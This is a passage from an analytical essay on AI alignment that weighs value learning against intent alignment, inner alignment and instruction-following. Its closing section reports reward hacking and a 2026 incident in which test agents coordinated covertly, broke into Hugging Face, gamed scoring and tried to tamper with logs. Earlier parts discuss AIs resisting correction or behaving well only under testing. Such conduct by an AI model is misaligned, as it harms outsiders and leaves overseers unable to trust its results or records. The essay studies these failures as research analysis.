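Another objection is that an inaccurate model can still be a useful guide. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that economists' theories of rationality mostly described people poorly but had been useful for building systems that achieve goals. In his later interview with Filan, he described the assumption that a person knows a fixed reward function from the start as "wrong but perhaps useful". He regards assistance games mainly as a tool for analysing designs. He did not claim that building current systems as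 solutions to such games would by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction, because present methods can't track the necessary uncertainty.

These remarks weaken the argument for solving embedded agency first, though they were not a direct reply to it. If designers use an idealised game only to find possible problems, it matters less that no physical AI could play it perfectly. Demski and Garrabrant also accept that a theory can be useful even if nobody could run it as a program. They object that AIXI leaves out some of the problems altogether, so a better approximation to it would leave them out too. A designer who relied on assistance games alone could thoroughly analyse how an AI learns from a person and never consider whether the AI might rewrite its own beliefs.

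Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that it is probably a mistake to design systems that become fully rational in the limit, and that managing goals may matter as much as achieving them. In the earlier interview, he suggested aiming for a less ambitious target that designers could reach reliably. If he is right, designers may not need a complete theory of ideal embedded agents, but they would still need to understand limited ones, because every physical system is limited.

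One of Hadfield-Menell's own examples shows that this is difficult even without self-reference. A chess program helps a player, but 90 per cent of its suggestions are bad moves. Most people would say that it isn't aligned with her. Suppose she then learns that the program searches for ways for her to win, and always finds one if it is within 10 steps, but usually runs out of computing power first. People who hear this version first almost always call the program aligned but stupid. Hadfield-Menell would probably not call it aligned if someone had deliberately chosen its rules of thumb to make her lose, but he isn't sure about the case where they just happened to be bad. He and his colleagues have spent a lot of time trying to work out what alignment means for a system that falls short of the best possible behaviour.

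The chess example suggests that the two fields share some of their problems, which is a reason to work on both at once. They already exchange ideas. Dewey proposed his design in a paper about learning values, and it is now part of the study of embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant compare their own work to science and most other alignment research to engineering, but they don't call for the other research to stop. An assistant that learns which drink to bring can be useful long before there is a theory of embedded agency. The argument for waiting for that theory is much stronger for an AI that would rewrite its own program and optimise without limit for whatever values it had learned, since people might have no chance to correct it afterwards.

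## Is value learning the most urgent problem in alignment?

Several groups of researchers would give value learning a lower priority. Some want a theory of embedded agency first, some think an AI only needs to be trying to help, and others think the hard part is getting a system to pursue any chosen goal at all. They often talk past each other, partly because a problem can be urgent in different ways.

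A problem may be urgent because people need the solution before they build something they can't undo. Brakes are urgent in this sense for a new car, even though every car maker knows how to build them. Other people call a problem urgent because it is the hardest, and so the most likely to remain unsolved when everything else is ready. Funders often mean that a problem will stay unsolved without a special effort, perhaps because no company has a reason to work on it.

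Suppose a good outcome requires an AI that knows what people want and reliably acts on that knowledge. Suppose also that commercial work alone has a 90 per cent chance of solving the first problem in time and a 20 per cent chance of solving the second. If the two are independent, the chance of solving both is 18 per cent. Research that raises the first chance to 95 per cent would bring the total to 19 per cent, while research that raises the second to 30 per cent would bring it to 27 per cent. But if research couldn't improve the second chance at all, the harder problem would be a poor one to fund. Much of the disagreement about value learning is over what these numbers should be.

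### Fixed objectives as the root error

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* makes the best-known case for putting values first. AI researchers have usually called a machine intelligent if it acts in ways likely to achieve its objectives, and have left people to supply those objectives. Russell thinks this definition is a mistake, because people can't state everything they care about. A more capable machine will get further in pursuing the wrong objective and will be harder to stop.

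Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Assistance games are a mathematical version of this idea. If Russell is right, value learning is needed first, because making a machine with a fixed objective more capable makes the error worse. Petersen also thinks designing a superintelligence to learn values like ours may be the best hope, because human values seem too complex to program.

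One difficulty is that uncertainty keeps a machine willing to accept correction only under fairly strict conditions, such as having the true values among its candidates. Another is that today's systems don't fit Russell's description very well. Programmers train a language model by rewarding some of its outputs, rather than by giving it an objective to look up and maximise, so nobody wrote the resulting network's goals, if it has any. A company that agreed with Russell would still have to work out how to make such a network uncertain about human preferences in the right way.

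Rohin Shah, whose experiments on learning people's biases were described earlier, gave another reason for doubt in Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). Even if IRL became as good as people are at inferring what others want, he would not want an AI to optimise the inferred values far into the future, because people haven't thought about many of the situations it would face. If people could exist as software, for example, someone could copy herself millions of times and decide every election. An AI that had learned today's commitment to equal votes might have to count every copy's vote.

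Updating the learned values as people change doesn't fully solve this. An AI that maximises its current estimate has a reason to prevent the update, and it may already have started plans that are hard to stop. Shah preferred AIs that do what people want at the moment and change as people do. His criticism applies most directly to an AI that learns a reward function once and then maximises it. Russell's machine is meant to stay uncertain about what people value, and Shah accepted that this might work, but he wasn't sure.

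### An AI that is trying to help

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Christiano called this *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that brings a woman tea because it is trying to do what she wants is aligned, even if she really wanted company. Learning more about her would help it assist her better without making it more aligned.

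Under this definition, an AI still has to learn about people. Christiano says that the phrase "what the operator wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. But the AI can do much of the learning after it is built. If it doesn't know whether someone prefers apples or oranges, it can weigh how much the choice matters, how confident it is and how annoying a question would be. To avoid a catastrophe, it may need to know only a few easy things, for example that people don't want to be killed or lose everything they own.

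In a comment on Christiano's post, Shah contrasted two ways of dividing up the work. The first is to define the behaviour people want, which ambitious value learning attempts to do, and then build a system that optimises for it. The second is to build a system that is motivated to help and then make it competent.

| | Definition and optimisation | Motivation and competence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small error | Optimisation can turn a slightly wrong definition into a very bad outcome | A well-motivated AI makes mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones |
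| Human precedent | Nobody can work out the best possible behaviour for another person's goals | People often sincerely try to help each other |
| Contact with people | Hard to fit in once the definition is complete | The AI can ask questions and accept corrections |
| Theory | Precise mathematics, with many negative results | Informal, with little work done by 2018 |

Shah thought the urgent difficulty was in the motivation part. He expected a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their values and should avoid irreversible actions until they do.

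Another commenter replied that this is easy to recognise but hard to do, because an AI can't tell which actions are irreversible in a way that matters unless it already knows something about values. For someone who cares only about preventing suffering, spending resources on anything except stopping the colonisation of space might be an irreversible mistake. A well-meaning AI could also damage people's values by accident, for example by giving them power faster than their moral judgement could adapt, inventing entertainment they can't resist, or producing a persuasive but wrong philosophical argument. The commenter accepted the division into motivation and competence, but not the claim that everything urgent falls under motivation.

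Christiano conceded part of this. He said he should not have used a definition to suggest which research matters more, and that alignment in his sense did not obviously deserve priority over these other problems. He still wanted separate names for them because they probably need different methods. The concession matters because anyone who counts problems outside the definition as less urgent has already assumed that alignment comes first, which was the point in dispute.

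Christiano had already considered how far an AI could get without knowing people's ultimate values, in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015). The narrow approach has an obvious weakness. A clever enough machine could make long-term plans much better than human ones, and people will eventually want to use that ability for more than correcting errors they could spot themselves. He gave three reasons to think narrow learning could still be enough:

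- *Instrumental goals.* An AI could learn that people want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources and understand the world better, and could pursue these aims with all its ingenuity. People could decide later what the resources were for.
- *Process.* An AI could help someone think through a hard question by removing errors that she would recognise as errors. People could then define what is valuable as whatever they would judge valuable after long deliberation of this kind.
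- *Bootstrapping.* People who have help with short-term goals may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves.

Under these suggestions, an AI would still have to learn something about human values, though what it has to learn may be easier. An AI that acquires resources in an unfamiliar situation has to decide which ones are worth having, which is hard without some idea of their eventual use. It would also have to keep treating them as means rather than ends. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent that gave a stepping stone too much value stayed there forever. Christiano acknowledges that an AI would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", which could become ambiguous in new circumstances just as "consent" could. But learning what control means is probably easier than learning what all future societies should be like, and the AI could keep asking as circumstances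 changed.

### Getting a system to pursue a chosen goal

Christiano's definition assumes that engineers can produce an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that training might not achieve this. It distinguished the *outer* problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want from the *inner* problem of making the trained program's own goal match that objective. Even if value learning completely solved the outer problem, the inner problem could remain.

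A program with the wrong goal may do well in training because that goal happened to correlate with reward, or because behaving well is a way to achieve the goal later. Soares has long held that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a smaller part.

Language models reopened the question of how hard it is to choose what an AI should aim for. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) distinguished three things an AI might do: *understand* human values without sharing that knowledge, *specify* them by giving people usable judgements of which outcomes are good, or *care* about them. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made a lot of progress on specification, because it usually did what users meant and answered moral questions nearly as reasonably as an ordinary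 person. On this view, developers could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function.

Barnett argued that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected specification to be hard and should now be more optimistic. He cited Soares's earlier statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because its instructions leave out most of what Mickey cares about. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the institute had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

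Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. He thought the complexity of values matters because engineers have to get something complex into an AI's preferences, using methods that would be unreliable even for something simple. He compared improving the predictions to putting smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help if the machine could work but would do little to make it possible.

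Soares answered that resolving ordinary moral dilemmas is different from finding something that stays good when a superintelligence optimises it. A person's idea of a good future contains much more than her answers to dilemmas. If designers told a superintelligence to do whatever a language model's picture of a human would approve after long reflection, small flaws in that picture could greatly change the outcome. One sceptic in the discussion added that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Another participant objected that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge of the world.

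Barnett and Soares partly meant different things by "values". Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked, while Soares meant what people would want after much more knowledge and reflection, which no current test can check a model's answers against. GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that values in Barnett's narrow sense are easier to specify than many had expected, but much weaker evidence about values in Soares's more ambitious sense. They also agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Soares thought that designers should probably specify values indirectly, by pointing to people's considered judgement, and that value learning was not all that hard if this worked. He said most of the difficulty lay in making an AI pursue those values.

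According to a technical argument from the same discussion, a better understanding of values might not make an AI more likely to adopt them. Suppose each extra bit a network needs to represent a goal makes training half as likely to produce that goal. In a crude network, "what people want" might take 1,000 bits to represent and "what gets a high rating" 990. A better network already contains both concepts and needs perhaps 20 bits to refer to the first and 10 to refer to the second. Human values have become far easier to represent, but the difference is still 10 bits, so training still favours the rating by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. The odds depend on this difference, which nobody has measured for a real model.

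The opposite error is to assume that a model doesn't care about what it understands. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only be predicting moral answers or lying about its motives. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises, as a person's would, but adds that this doesn't show smarter AIs will be easy to align. Others in the 2023 discussion asked what evidence about a network's inner workings would justify saying that it merely predicts. There is currently little such evidence for either view, so both sides rely mostly on behaviour, which has the same limits as evidence about AIs as it has about people.

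### How exact the motives have to be

In an essay on how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much error in those motives people could survive. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will give AIs strange drives that will be catastrophic once the AIs are powerful. Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would probably leave almost nothing people value, and that present methods can't get such goals exactly right.

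Carlsmith argues that designers can aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, without resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such an AI needs a strong aversion to certain kinds of action, but it doesn't need the right opinion about the distant future. The aversion can be imperfect, or even quite unlike a human conscience, so long as it holds in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though some pictures fool them that would never fool a person.

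Carlsmith also sees a gap in the comparison with evolution that Soares used in his original case for value learning. Natural selection couldn't have made people care about genetic fitness directly, because until recently people had no concept of it. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so later training could make it care about them directly. He doesn't think having the concepts guarantees this, since a model can have a concept without being motivated by it.

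However, he warns that an AI with some long-term goal and an aversion to specific bad acts may look for the nearest bad act that its aversion doesn't cover. It may also behave well only while it thinks people are testing it. Strange motives make both risks harder to predict, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives to reject opportunities for power. He is more optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds more dangerous ones.

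If Carlsmith is right, ambitious value learning may be the hardest problem in alignment but not one that people need to solve first. Anyone who expects instruction-following to fail as AIs become more capable will disagree. If it does fail, the fallback would be an AI whose values people could trust without further correction, and nobody knows how to build one.

### How companies specify values now

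Leading developers mostly tell their models in words how to behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In the training method it described in 2022, a model compares replies against written principles, and its judgements replace some human ratings. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how it wants its models to behave. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praises the document's detail and openness, but his largest criticisms of it concern the long term. Companies still train reward models on comparison data.

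Written rules still depend on data for their meaning, even though they may look like the hand-written goals that value learning was supposed to replace. A rule such as "be honest" doesn't define honesty, so the model has to use the meaning it learned from human writing. Companies have therefore adopted part of the original proposal, but few try to infer a person's reward function from her everyday actions. Comparison data comes closest to IRL, and it has the problems of biased raters and raters who see only part of the work.

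Explicit research on assistance has become a small field. The entry *Assistance games, assistive agents* in Shallow Review's 2025 survey of technical AI safety lists five outputs and a handful of researchers, including Russell, Skalse and Anca Dragan. The outputs include AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant, and the two papers on empowerment. The count understates the work on learning from people, because the entry leaves out most research on human feedback for language models.

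In 2026, Lawrence Chan concluded that almost nobody in AI safety had built on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, his 2019 paper on helping people who are still discovering what they like. By 2022, companies had settled on reward models, a much cruder method than he and others had proposed. It had no person acting alongside the AI and no explicit uncertainty about what that person wanted. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory, and that researchers had good reason to abandon such formalisms. He adds that language models did turn out to have some of the problems researchers had found in the naive plan of running IRL on the internet.

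His verdict is more credible because he had good reason to want the field to succeed, but it is one person's judgement, and recent work complicates it. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled up assistance games, though only in *Minecraft*. In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues returned to the problem of people who are still learning their own preferences.

Narrow value learning seems unlikely to be neglected, because companies profit when an assistant understands a request, and they can easily collect ratings of poems or computer programs. They have much less reason to work out what people would want on reflection, and no comparable way to collect data on what makes a society just. Ambitious value learning is therefore more likely to be neglected. But a field may also be small because researchers left a problem that wasn't worth solving, so a funder would need some reason to think that more work would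 help.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Recent failures give some evidence about whether AIs don't know what people want or know but fail to act on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, studied *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. Its researchers read the reasoning that models wrote out before acting. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), the systems cheated even though they knew it went against users' intentions.

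A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had been using an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs.

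This is hard to explain as ignorance, because an agent that believed OpenAI approved of its methods would have had little reason to interfere with the logs. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that judged another's conduct malicious and refused to take part, so at least that agent could work out what people would object to. Its refusal doesn't prove that the others reached the same judgement and ignored it, since they may have seen different messages or never considered the question. But an agent doesn't need a theory of human values to know that a company doesn't want its tests to end in a break-in.

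The agents' motives are less clear than their knowledge. OpenAI first reported that they had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Greenblatt's summary puts more emphasis on their efforts to deceive the scoring system. The break-in alone would fit either aim, much as the poker player's call fitted two opposite goals. The investigators could read what the agents wrote, but written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced an action. They also had little time. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on one week of activity, according to the opening statement of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). Some readers criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms of the investigators' access.

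OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes other failures, which occurred when the company's staff made limited use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI says that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that the company's existing tests had missed these failures. It paused access, then partly restored it after adding new tests, further alignment training, monitoring of whole runs and more control for users. These measures mostly aim to detect and prevent bad actions, although greater control also lets users show the model what they want.

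Persistence affects how much error people can tolerate in an AI's motives. Suppose a model rejects an unauthorised shortcut 99.9 per cent of the time, and each opportunity is independent. The chance that it takes at least one shortcut is about 5 per cent in a task with 50 opportunities and 63 per cent in a task with 1,000. Reliability that is good enough for answering questions may therefore be far too low for agents that work for days, even if their motives stay the same.

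Shah said in June 2026 that models trained on tasks lasting a week at most would probably learn to seek short-term reward rather than ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. The July incident fits the first half of his prediction, since the agents were apparently seeking a test score. But it also shows that agents with so limited a goal can coordinate for days and harm outsiders. It weakens the case for Carlsmith's hope that safe instruction-following will generalise at least as well as it has so far, though he would rightly ask how often similar agents stayed within their limits.

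These cases suggest that getting present systems to act on simple wishes they already understand is more urgent than teaching them subtler ones. But the cases don't entirely separate that problem from value learning, because flawed rewards may have produced the agents' motives. If training gave high rewards to undetected cheating, the reward function failed to express what OpenAI wanted, even though the agents could have described OpenAI's wishes correctly. METR has asked companies to investigate what motives lay behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. If an investigation finds that the rewards favoured cheating, better methods of learning rewards from people would be part of the remedy. If the rewards consistently penalised cheating and the agents cheated anyway, the main fault lies in how training turns rewards into motives, and more accurate rewards would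 not be enough to fix it.
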